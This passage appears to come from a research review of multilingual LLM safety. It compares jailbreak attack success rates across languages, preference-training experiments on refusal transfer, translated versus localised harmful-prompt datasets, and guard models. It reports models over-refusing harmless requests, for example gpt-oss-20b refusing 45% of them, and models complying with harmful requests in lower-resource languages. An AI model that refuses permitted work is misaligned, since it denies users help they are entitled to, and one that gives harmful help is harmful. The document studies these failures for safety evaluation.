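The judge did worst in Japanese, a high-resource language, and much better in Swahili, so the amount of text available in a language is a poor guide to whether a judge will work in it. But most languages had few annotators, and the Cantonese test left out the jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

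The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted them because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The response explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge rated it acceptable, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test. This error makes a model look safer than it is, especially in languages where the model often answers this way.

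Other results are more reassuring. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports more than 92% agreement between a judge and people, averaged over ten languages. The three models that Krasnodębska and colleagues used to label prompts gave identical labels in more than 90% of cases, and agreement was if anything steadier in Lithuanian, Latvian and Slovak. But nearly all of those prompts were meant to be harmful, which raises raw agreement. The ten-language average in the first paper could also hide a language where agreement was as poor as it was for Japanese in the joint exercise.

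People can apply one standard across languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), human annotators agreed about as well in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin as in English, with kappas between 0.64 and 1.00. Having native speakers check even a few hundred responses would show whether a judge is reliable in a given language.

### Answers that are safe by accident

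Guard models may classify a garbled reply as harmless, but some judges are stricter. The judge in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) counts a garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language reply as a failure to refuse, unless it clearly declines the request.

Counting garbled replies as safe can hide a gap. In the Yoruba and Pidgin study, Qwen3 32B had an ASR of 1% in Yoruba, the lowest of the six models, because it understood almost none of the prompts. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured the effect in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Harmful responses fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages, mostly because responses that failed to do the task at all rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Refusals stayed near 25%. If the failed responses are excluded, the harmful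 share is about 70% in English and 68% in the other languages.

Labelling incoherent replies separately from harmful and safe ones solves much of this problem. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, counts off-target and incoherent replies as "deflected". Harmful and deflected replies combined were more common in its lower-resource languages, a pattern that neither rate showed clearly alone. *AfriGuard* (2026) rates safety and language quality separately, and gives no credit for safety to a reply that avoids harm only because it is incoherent.

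### Which gaps survive

For strong models, the French gap on MGSM and most other gaps on that test should be discounted. Differences of a few points on machine-translated multiple-choice tests should be discounted too, unless someone has checked the translations. Even a large gap can be mostly measurement error. On MGSM, Gemma 3 27B scored 53.2 points lower in Bengali than in English, but the gap fell to 8.8 points after correction.

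A gap is more convincing when it appears on tests that different people built in different ways, as the Yoruba gap does. The models that Ojewale and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on Belebele and badly on CL-IFEval, whose translations native speakers had checked. The Swahili gaps of gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B are also credible because they remained after Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the grading.

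Small differences in safety between languages are harder to trust than large ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference between Russian and Hindi is larger than the margin of error, but that margin probably doesn't cover mistakes by the grader. A grader that missed slightly more harmful answers in Hindi could produce the whole difference. By contrast, Krasnodębska and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.60% in English and 34.55% in Latvian for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The judges would have had to mislabel about a third of the Latvian answers to create that gap.

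The joint exercise gives the best evidence that some safety gaps are real, because its safety rates are based on human labels. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The gap was widest for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably.

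## Training experiments that change the language of the preference data

Training experiments help show whether English preference data is enough, which scores for finished models can't show. Researchers train several copies of one model, each on preference pairs in a different mix of languages, and give all the copies the same test.

### Twelve European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran this experiment on refusals, using their RefusEU pairs. They started from 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama that other people had modified to remove refusals. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test requests, respectively. They then trained each model with DPO on four mixes of languages. Every language contributed 2,889 pairs, so mixes with more languages were also larger. The table gives the ASR after training, averaged over the six high-resource and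 the six low-resource languages.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

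English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but it left the 70B model much less safe in low-resource languages. The attack success rate was highest in Slovenian, at 19.80%, and fell to 1.47% with the balanced mix. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data alone does not make a model safe in other languages.

The 8B results don't support that conclusion. Averaged over all 12 languages, the ASR was 2.52% after English-only training and 3.52% after balanced training. The researchers write that the balanced mix gave the lowest ASR for both models, but in their table it gave the 8B model the highest of the four. The balanced mix did no better than English-only training on two other test sets. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the 8B model's ASR was 0.99% after English-only training and 2.23% after balanced training. On PolygloToxicityPrompts,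 it was about 3% after either.

### Separating language from quantity

The balanced mix had 12 times as many preference pairs as the English-only one, and every model was trained for three epochs. The 70B model trained only on English pairs may have done badly in Slovenian because its preference data included no Slovenian, or because it was trained on a twelfth as many pairs. Distinguishing these explanations would require training on 2,889 pairs spread over all 12 languages, or on 34,668 pairs in English.

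The mix of six high-resource languages partly separates the effect of language from the effect of quantity. It had six times as many pairs as the English-only mix but none in a low-resource language, and it cut the 70B model's low-resource ASR by 43%, from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the six low-resource languages only doubled the number of pairs, yet it cut the ASR by a further 85%. If only quantity mattered, the sixfold increase should have had the larger effect, so data in the target languages probably helped the 70B model.

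The balanced mixes with and without English are also nearly equal in size, since leaving English out removes only a twelfth of the data. Leaving it out raised the 70B model's overall ASR from 0.47% to 2.01% but lowered the 8B model's from 3.52% to 2.13%. It is hard to see why English data would help one model and harm the other. The paper gives one result per mix, so differences of a point or two could be variation between training runs.

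Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, using 2,889 pairs each time, so the amount of data did not differ. The table compares English-only training with training in the language of the test, and also reports language consistency.

| Test language | ASR: trained in English | ASR: trained in test language | Consistency: trained in English | Consistency: trained in test language |
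|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.67% | 1.21% | 44.6% | 17.0% |
| Italian | 2.86% | 4.71% | 84.1% | 99.8% |
| French | 4.29% | 1.14% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Spanish | 0.43% | 0.79% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Portuguese | 0.36% | 4.86% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Polish | 2.04% | 3.43% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Czech | 2.41% | 1.24% | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Slovak | 3.63% | 5.00% | 23.4% | 48.1% |
| Slovenian | 2.09% | 1.57% | 43.7% | 74.6% |
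| Lithuanian | 3.41% | 4.96% | 57.6% | 57.1% |
| Latvian | 6.16% | 8.07% | 53.2% | 51.7% |

In seven of the 11 languages, training on English pairs made the model safer than training on the same number of pairs in that language. English also worked best overall. The English-trained model had an average ASR of 2.5% across all 12 languages, compared with 3.5% for the French-trained model and 20.8% for the Latvian-trained one.

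Weaker pairs could be part of the reason for the Latvian result, but they don't fully explain it. A researcher checked 100 pairs per language in English translation and found that the rejected response was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones. The model learns less about what to refuse from a pair whose rejected response is harmless. However, the count was also 63 for French and 57 for German, and training in those languages worked well. Similarity between languages doesn't fully explain the results either. Spanish training carried over well to Portuguese, as the researchers point out. But the French-trained model had a higher ASR in Italian (13.4%) than in Czech (1.9%), which is less closely related to French.

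English-only training looks worse when language consistency, the share of requests a model answers in the language of the request, is also considered. After English-only training, the 8B model answered 23.4% of Slovak requests in Slovak, so at most 23.4% of its answers to those requests can have been both safe and in Slovak. After balanced training, Slovak consistency was higher, at 62.5%, but French consistency fell to 22.3%, from 97.9% before training. Averaged over all 12 languages, consistency fell from 91% to about 69% after either kind of training.

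After English-only training, the 70B model nearly always replied in the language of the prompt. This may be why it was less safe than the 8B model in low-resource languages. A model that switches to English can reuse the refusals it has just learned, but one that replies in Slovenian has to refuse in a language this training did not cover. Measuring ASR separately for replies in each language would test this explanation.

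Balanced training had a drawback for the 70B model too. On a small set of harmless writing tasks in low-resource languages, a judge's average rating for correctness fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5. Scores on Global MMLU hardly changed.

### Conflicting results from 2024

Researchers had reached opposite conclusions about transfer between languages before RefusEU. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated an English preference dataset and used it to train Llama 2 7B in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They fine-tuned the model on good responses, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the translated pairs.

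Fine-tuning lowered the share of relevant answers, excluding nonsense, that were harmful from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid much of this improvement, raising the shares to 66.0% and 78.0%.

The benefit in low-resource languages looks even smaller when harmful answers are counted as a share of all requests, as ASR does. Only 24.8% of the low-resource answers were relevant before fine-tuning, and 28.2% were relevant after it. Multiplying the average share of relevant answers by the average share of those that were harmful gives a rough ASR of 20% both before and after. The model gave harmful answers to a smaller share of the requests it understood, but it also understood more requests. In the high-resource languages, the same calculation gives a fall from about 26% to 22%.

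Shen and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of low-resource text in pretraining. As evidence, they fine-tuned ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text, and found a lower share of harmful responses in low-resource languages (68.2% against 70.6%). But the share also fell by 2.4 points in high-resource languages. The extra pretraining seems to have helped both groups slightly, which doesn't explain the gap between them.

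In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported that preference tuning in English greatly reduced toxicity in other languages, without any translation of the training data. They applied DPO to about 24,600 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then had the models continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. The rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers think the larger models improved less because training updated under 2% of those models' parameters.

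The two studies differ in task and languages. A model can make a continuation less toxic by avoiding insults and obscenities, but to refuse a request it has to recognise what the user wants. Li and colleagues used an automatic toxicity scorer that covers only high- and medium-resource languages, so they could not test Hausa or Igbo. Even among their 17 languages, mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which were among the four with the least text in its pretraining data.

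Later work confirmed the transfer but found a side effect. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, tested seven models in up to 20 languages and selected those that showed bias and toxicity but could usually reply in the language of the prompt. They trained only these models, using English data. DPO reduced toxicity in other languages, but the models then replied less fluently and less often in the language of the prompt. In one example, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with toxic German before training and with harmless text in another language afterwards. They scored toxicity only on replies in the right language, so the switching did not create the apparent improvement, but it may make the safer model's answers less useful to a German speaker. Transfer was weaker in lower-resource languages, and a language's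 share of the pretraining data predicted transfer better than the similarity of the model's representations did.

Supervised fine-tuning did little to reduce toxicity in that study. It was more successful in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), which used parallel pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Across 392 configurations, training in one language and transferring to others worked better than training on a multilingual mix, and Indo-European languages gained most.

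Results on harmful requests in low-resource languages remain closer to those of Shen and colleagues. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained DPO baselines on multilingual safety questions. On MultiJail, one DPO-trained model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.9% in Thai and 94.9% in Swahili, and another had 1.9% and 53.3%. Both models had far lower rates in Javanese (23.2% and 6.7%) than in Swahili, although the study classes both languages as low-resource. Swahili training data doesn't guarantee an improvement either. When Zhao and colleagues included Swahili pairs, ASR fell sharply on one test but barely fell on the other. For general helpfulness, *Language Chain in Alignment* found that DPO on target-language pairs usually improved on supervised fine-tuning in high- and medium-resource languages, but not reliably in low-resource ones.

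### More languages for the same amount of data

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, kept the amount of data the same while changing its language. They trained Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model for 23 languages, on 50,000 prompts that were either all in English or split equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The prompts were ordinary instructions, so the experiment concerns helpfulness rather than refusals.

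The researchers also compared two ways of training. DPO is offline, so the model learns from a fixed set of responses. They also used RLOO, an online method in which the model writes new responses as it learns and a reward model scores them. They had the model write two responses to each prompt and judged each by how its score compared with the other's. The table shows results for languages that were not in the preference data.

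| Training data | Method | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO (offline) | 42.9% | 40.9% | 2.0 points |
| English only | RLOO (online) | 46.3% | 39.3% | 7.3 points |
| Five languages | DPO (offline) | 43.3% | 39.5% | 3.8 points |
| Five languages | RLOO (online) | 54.9% | 35.5% | 19.4 points |

Some comparisons ended in ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement if it exceeds the loss rate. Training on English data alone helped a little in other languages. Splitting the same number of prompts among five languages helped much more, but only with online training. The English-only average covers 22 unseen languages and the five-language average covers 18, so the two aren't strictly comparable. However, such a small difference in coverage is unlikely to explain a 12-point change.

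The way Dang and colleagues built their pairs suggests another reason for the gain. For each non-English prompt, one model answered directly in that language, while another answered in English and machine translation converted its answer into the target language. The reward model preferred the direct answer about 91% of the time. Training on these pairs teaches a model to avoid the stiff wording of machine translation, a lesson English pairs can't provide. Some of the benefit of the extra languages may come from more natural writing rather than better transfer of preferences.

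Training on all 23 languages instead of five, with the same amount of data, did not improve RLOO's overall win rate, which stayed at about 54%. The same change raised DPO's win rate from 43.8% to 47.0%, and increasing the data to 230,000 prompts raised it to 50.2%. A developer using DPO therefore has more reason to collect data in every language than one using RLOO. Aya 23 already supported all 23 languages, so the experiment does not show what happens in a language the model barely knows.

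A larger experiment from August 2026 includes two such languages, though it trains reasoning rather than preferences. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models on puzzles whose answers a program can check. Each run had 500 steps of 64 prompts in one of 11 languages, with a reward for reasoning in English. On the kinds of puzzle used in training, the gains depended on the language:

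| Test language | Gain: trained in English | Gain: trained in test language | Gain: trained in all 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 points | 25.6 points | 23.2 points |
| Telugu | 18.9 points | 31.2 points | 22.6 points |
| Swahili | 17.3 points | 32.2 points | 20.7 points |

English training achieved 85% of the possible gain in French but only 54% in Swahili. Training on a mix of all 11 languages did only slightly better in Swahili than English training did, because only one-eleventh of the prompts were in Swahili. On new kinds of puzzle, training in French no longer had an advantage, as French and English training both raised French scores by just under nine points. Dobler and colleagues also found that training in some languages caused sharp losses in others, depending on the model.

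For reasoning models, the reasoning in the training examples can be translated as well as the prompts. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, tested whether this helps, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 1,000 safety examples. On a jailbreak test in five languages, the average share of safe answers was 37% before training, 66% after English-only training, 81% with translated prompts, and 83% when the reasoning was translated too. If the multilingual sets added translated copies of every example, they were also larger than the English one, which is the same weakness as in RefusEU. Comparing the two translated versions with each other avoids that problem, and they differ by only two points.

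The language of the prompt can also matter when the preferred and rejected responses are in different languages, as they could be in *CroCo*. Results there were best when the prompt was in the language of the preferred response. Putting it in the language of the rejected response lowered scores in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French.

### Whether reward models need translated data

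Online training needs a reward model that can score responses in the target language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found that a reward model trained in one language can guide training in another, sometimes better than one trained in the target language. Human judges agreed with that result.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. From each of two small models, they trained one reward model on the English pairs and one on each translation. They then tested how often the reward models picked the better of two responses in the target language, where guessing would score 50%.

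| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B: translated data | Llama 3.2 3B: English data | Qwen 2.5 3B: translated data | Qwen 2.5 3B: English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

English data outperformed translated data in every comparison, but much of the advantage came from mathematics and programming questions. For Llama in Chinese, English data scored 26.7 points higher on these questions and 14.0 points lower on ordinary chat. Without them, translated data would have been better in Chinese by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. Machine translation may have damaged the code and formulas in the training pairs. On safety questions, English data was better in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

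Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to choose training pairs for a larger Qwen model. Choosing with the English-trained reward model worked better in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and about equally well in Chinese. This is good evidence against machine-translating preference data for a reward model in those languages. It can't show that English pairs would work better than pairs Spanish speakers wrote themselves.

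The reward model of Shen and colleagues appears to conflict with Hong and colleagues' results, largely because the two studies tested different languages. Shen and colleagues trained the model on translated pairs in all ten languages, and it picked the better response 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than guessing. Hong and colleagues tested four languages, none of them low-resource. Shen and colleagues also found the 14-point difference with only one model and one training method.

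Language can't be the whole explanation, because even in high-resource languages the older reward model was less accurate than nearly all of the newer ones trained on translated data. It was built on Llama 2, which was trained on little text in languages other than English, and it was evaluated on a different test. Hong and colleagues compared English data with translated data, whereas Shen and colleagues showed that translated data failed in Hausa and similar languages but didn't test an English-only reward model there. English data might do better in those languages, or it might also fail because the underlying model can't process the text well enough.

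*M-RewardBench* (2024) compared reward models in 23 languages and found that they performed significantly worse outside English. They were more accurate in languages with more resources and when the translations were better. Dang and colleagues' reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about as often across 23 languages (87.3%) as in English (87.9%). However, those languages include none of the five in which Shen and colleagues found reward models guessing. *Relic* (2025) notes that nearly all open reward models learn from high-resource languages, and tries to improve their judgement in low-resource Indian languages by showing them a few examples rather than retraining them.

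*CroCo* reports that two recent reward models beat those in the original M-RewardBench study. But a better reward model does not necessarily close the gap with English. *mR3* (2025) used a reward model trained on multilingual data to select DPO pairs for a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters. The Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on a multilingual test, but it rose more in English, from 49.1% to 57.3%.

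## Comparisons of translated and locally adapted data

Even an accurate translation of an English safety dataset covers only the harms in the original. There are two positions on how much this matters.

On one view, the rules behind a refusal are universal. Helping someone poison a neighbour is wrong in any country, so a model that refuses in English only needs to understand the same request in Hausa. A developer who believes this should spend the budget on good translation. On the other view, harms and norms are partly local. A model can't flag an insult it doesn't recognise, so people who know the culture have to supply the examples.

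For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and label each harm as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as encouraging suicide, but recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt suggests that the Badjao should not go to school. To recognise the harm, a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the education system has left out.

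The writers marked 34% of the prompts as local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. They chose their own topics, so these shares don't measure how common local harms are in real use. The researchers then trained an early version of Aya 23 8B on synthetic variants of the prompts. Training only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, more than training only on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced harmful answers to local prompts, but by less. Transfer in both directions supports the universal view, but developers who translate general safety data rely on the weaker direction, from global to local.

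### One English seed, three versions

*How I Aligned Your Model* introduces MSafeTemp, a much larger dataset from October 2026 that makes it possible to compare translated and localised prompts. A localised prompt is in the target language and also refers to people, events or harms of the target culture. Well-aligned models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the paper removes the harmful words before translation.

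One of their English seeds asks for a message that encourages bullying. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, replaces the few words that carry the harm with labelled blanks for the group addressed, the activity and the victim. The remaining template is harmless, so the model will translate it into German. It then fills the blanks in three ways:

- The translated version uses generic harmful details. In the German example, football fans harass a referee.
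- The localised version uses details from the target culture, in this case a far-right movement and naturalised citizens.
- The harmless version turns the template into an ordinary request, which could be a message encouraging students to join in a classmate's birthday.

A second model checks the templates and the finished prompts. The local details come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists groups, organisations, events and institutions. Language models wrote and checked the cards, and the researchers reviewed by hand only the cards for a few languages they knew. Local details suited only 27% to 28% of the templates.

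The researchers expanded 200 seeds from HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages and used these only for testing. They expanded another 2,500 seeds from WildGuardMix, nearly all of them written as jailbreaks, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They used 2,000 of these seeds for training and held out 500 for testing. They kept all versions of a seed on the same side of that split, so no model trained on a variant of a test prompt.

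### Results for translated and localised prompts

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the harmful HarmBench prompts and over-refusal on the harmless ones. The second column covers English prompts that went through the template process but were not translated.

| Model | ASR: original English | ASR: English from template | ASR: translated | ASR: localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
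| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

Olmo 3.1 would have received a perfect score on an English test, but its attack success rate in translation averaged 13.7%. The rate was 2.4% in French, 24.4% in Greek and 25.1% in Bengali.

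Llama 3.3 was least safe in English, but language explains only part of the difference. Its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 13.0% to 8.0% when the researchers rebuilt the English prompts from templates, before any translation. That step accounts for about two-thirds of the drop from the original English prompts to the translated ones. The 13.0% figure is also based on only 200 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5% to 18.0%.

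Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-20b stayed below 1% on every version of the HarmBench and WildGuardMix prompts. However, gpt-oss-20b refused 45.1% of the harmless WildGuardMix prompts, and Qwen3.5 refused 17.0%.

### Why localised prompts find different failures

In language-by-language comparisons, localised prompts had a clearly lower attack success rate than translated ones for five of the seven models on HarmBench and six of the seven on WildGuardMix. This may be partly because the two averages cover different templates. The translated averages cover nearly all the templates, while the localised averages cover only the quarter or so that suited local details. If those are mostly requests about hatred or extremism, models may be more likely to refuse them.

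A smaller experiment in 12 languages supports this explanation for Olmo 3.1. It compared generic and local details in otherwise identical requests. Olmo's ASR was 14.0% with generic details and 13.3% with local ones, so most of the difference disappeared. Apertus 8B did slightly worse with local details (13.1% against 11.2%).

Even when the two rates are similar, a model can fail on different requests. Suppose it answers 12 of 100 requests harmfully when they are translated and 11 when they are localised, and 7 requests fail in both forms. The localised rate is lower, but 4 requests fail only when localised. The overlap is 7 of the 16 requests that fail in at least one form, or 0.44. In the experiment, it was 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. The smaller Olmo 3 7B, for example, refused all five generic versions of the German harassment request but wrote the message for the far-right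 movement.

Local knowledge may not have caused the extra failures. On WildGuardMix, models often answered a template harmfully with some generic details and refused it with others. Testing one set of details per template missed about half of the templates that could fail, so a second set of generic details might also reveal new failures. Comparing two generic sets would show how much of the difference is due to local content.

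### Disagreement about which prompts are harmless

Native or fluent speakers with experience in AI safety or related work checked a sample of the prompts in 11 languages, making 600 judgements. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They judged 19% of the prompts labelled "harmless" to be harmful, were unsure about 12%, and skipped 3%. Some thought a fictional or softened request still had a harmful purpose.

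The over-refusal rates are probably overstated, because some of those refusals may have been right. But mislabelling can't explain all of gpt-oss-20b's refusals. If 19% of the WildGuardMix prompts labelled harmless were really harmful and the model refused every one of them, it would still have refused about 32% of the rest.

The raters also gave the prompts an average of 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, but each language had only one or two raters, and the single Greek rater's average was 3.23. Most of the languages were European and none was African, so the ratings are weak evidence for the quality of the cultural cards for Yoruba or Swahili. The ASR figures depend on an automated judge, and audits have found weaknesses in such judges, but the main results mostly had the same direction with judges from another model family.

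### Training on both kinds of prompt

The researchers also trained models to refuse the harmful WildGuardMix prompts and answer the harmless ones. They began with supervised fine-tuning, mixing in general instruction data, and then applied DPO to pairs of each model's own responses. The table shows HarmBench results before and after both stages, with ASR measured on translated prompts.

| Model | ASR: 43 languages in the training data | ASR: 16 languages not in it | Over-refusal: English | Over-refusal: other languages |
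|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 20.8% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

The models became almost as safe in languages that were missing from the safety data as in those it covered. But Olmo also refused many more harmless requests outside English. For Llama, fine-tuning raised over-refusal in other languages to 14.1%, and DPO brought it back down to 5.3%. The DPO data had many examples that could teach a model to answer harmless requests. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs were for harmless prompts, because the fine-tuned model rarely gave the harmful answers needed to make pairs for harmful prompts.

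On MultiJail, a separate test, Llama's ASR fell from 1.4% to 0.4% in high-resource languages, from 4.1% to 0.5% in medium-resource ones and from 4.3% to 1.7% in low-resource ones. The training also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, from 84.0% to 68.5%. The researchers think the quality of the general data in the mix may be the cause.

Localised prompts in the unseen languages provide some of the best evidence for the universal view. Apertus had an ASR of 13.7% on them before training and 0.1% afterwards, although its safety data contained no examples in those languages. It seems to detect a request's harmful purpose without having been trained on the particular groups or events involved. But every localised prompt came from an English seed, so the test covers local versions of harms already in English datasets and can't show how a model handles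 harms with no English counterpart.

The experiment also can't show whether localised training data helped, because every training mix contained both translated and localised prompts. Training one copy of a model on translated prompts alone, with the same number of examples, would separate the two effects.

### Whether better translation is enough

If safety rules are universal, better translations should recover much of what a poor translation loses. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, tested this for general helpfulness in Hindi. They had Llama 3.1 405B translate English training examples, leaving code, web addresses and formulas unchanged, and compared the results with Google's translations. Another language model scored each translation on accuracy, fluency and other qualities, and a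 filter kept only those with full marks. A second filter checked that each translated answer still fitted its prompt.

They then fine-tuned a Hindi model with 4 billion parameters on 200,000 English examples plus different amounts of Hindi:

| Hindi examples added | Open questions (1–5) | Mathematics | Following instructions | Conversation (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 30.10% | 44.17% | 3.44 |
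| 40,000 filtered, Llama | 4.29 | 40.79% | 45.92% | 4.67 |
| 200,000 unfiltered, Llama | 4.18 | 43.44% | 43.77% | 4.43 |
| 40,000 filtered, Google | 4.24 | 37.45% | 44.65% | 4.37 |
| 200,000 unfiltered, Google | 4.05 | 44.50% | 46.63% | 4.55 |

With Llama's translations, the small filtered set scored higher than the full set on three of the four tests but lower in mathematics. With Google's translations, it scored lower on three of the four. A fifth of the data gave most of the benefit, but filtering did not always make up for the smaller amount.

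Filtering looks even less useful after DPO. Paul and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data at both stages with models trained on all the data. With Llama's translations, the model trained on all the data did slightly better on three tests but worse in conversation, which they measured with only 40 prompts. Filtering removed about half the data, so its main advantage may be that training takes less compute.

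The study can't show whether better translation improves refusals. Language models tend to refuse to translate unsafe text, so the researchers used Google to translate all of it, about 5% of the data, in both conditions. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on safety more directly by varying the quality of the translator.

### Adapting English data for guard models

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) also tested localisation on guard models, training the same base model on a translated English dataset with and without cultural adaptation. To adapt the data, one language model selected English examples tied to a particular culture, and another replaced names, places, festivals and similar details with equivalents from the target culture. Google then translated the results into eight languages.

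The researchers measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls if a guard misses harmful text or raises false alarms. Averaged over eight tests, a guard trained only on English scored 64.2. Translated data raised the score by 17.5 points to 81.7, and cultural adaptation raised it by another 1.1 to 82.8. The effect of adaptation ranged from a gain of 4.0 points on one test to small losses on two, including RTP-LX, which contains culturally specific toxicity.

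These results seem to favour the universal view, but the method left out some of the most useful evidence for differences in norms. After each adaptation, a panel of language models relabelled the text, and the researchers kept it only if the new label matched the original. This filter should have removed any remark that was harmless in its English setting but offensive in the new one. Joshi and colleagues also kept the English dataset's harm categories, which they acknowledge may miss culture-specific harms. Some adaptations were superficial or left the text unchanged. The small gain is therefore a fair estimate of what changing the details adds, but it provides little evidence about differences in norms.

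Guard models can also transfer to languages outside their training data. Increasing the number of training languages from two to four raised average F1 on prompts in 17 languages from 79.1 to 84.3. Training on 12 languages raised it only to 85.3.

### Data written locally

Data from Singapore supports the local view more strongly. People there often write in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other languages, and uses local slang. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents a small moderation classifier that the Singapore government now uses. Comments from local forums made up 78% of the classifier's roughly 26,000 training texts.

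A model trained only on public English datasets had an average F1 of 45.3. The same architecture scored 80.3 when trained only on local comments and 81.5 when trained on both. A language model had relabelled the English data for the project, so the original datasets' definitions of harm probably don't explain the gap. But the local comments had an advantage because they came from the same kind of forum as the team's own test set.

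This result is compatible with the view that safety rules are universal. The English-trained classifier may have failed because it couldn't interpret Singlish correctly, even if Singaporeans object to much the same things as everyone else. To separate language from norms, researchers would need examples that outsiders fully understand but judge differently than Singaporeans do.

The results for Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages, complicate the case for local data. On one Tamil test, a classifier trained only on Singlish scored 50.9. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments lowered its score to 23.1, perhaps because the translation model softened the toxic language or missed the context. The final classifier, trained without translated text but with some public English data, scored 66.5. The English data may therefore have helped considerably in Tamil, even though it barely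 changed the overall average.

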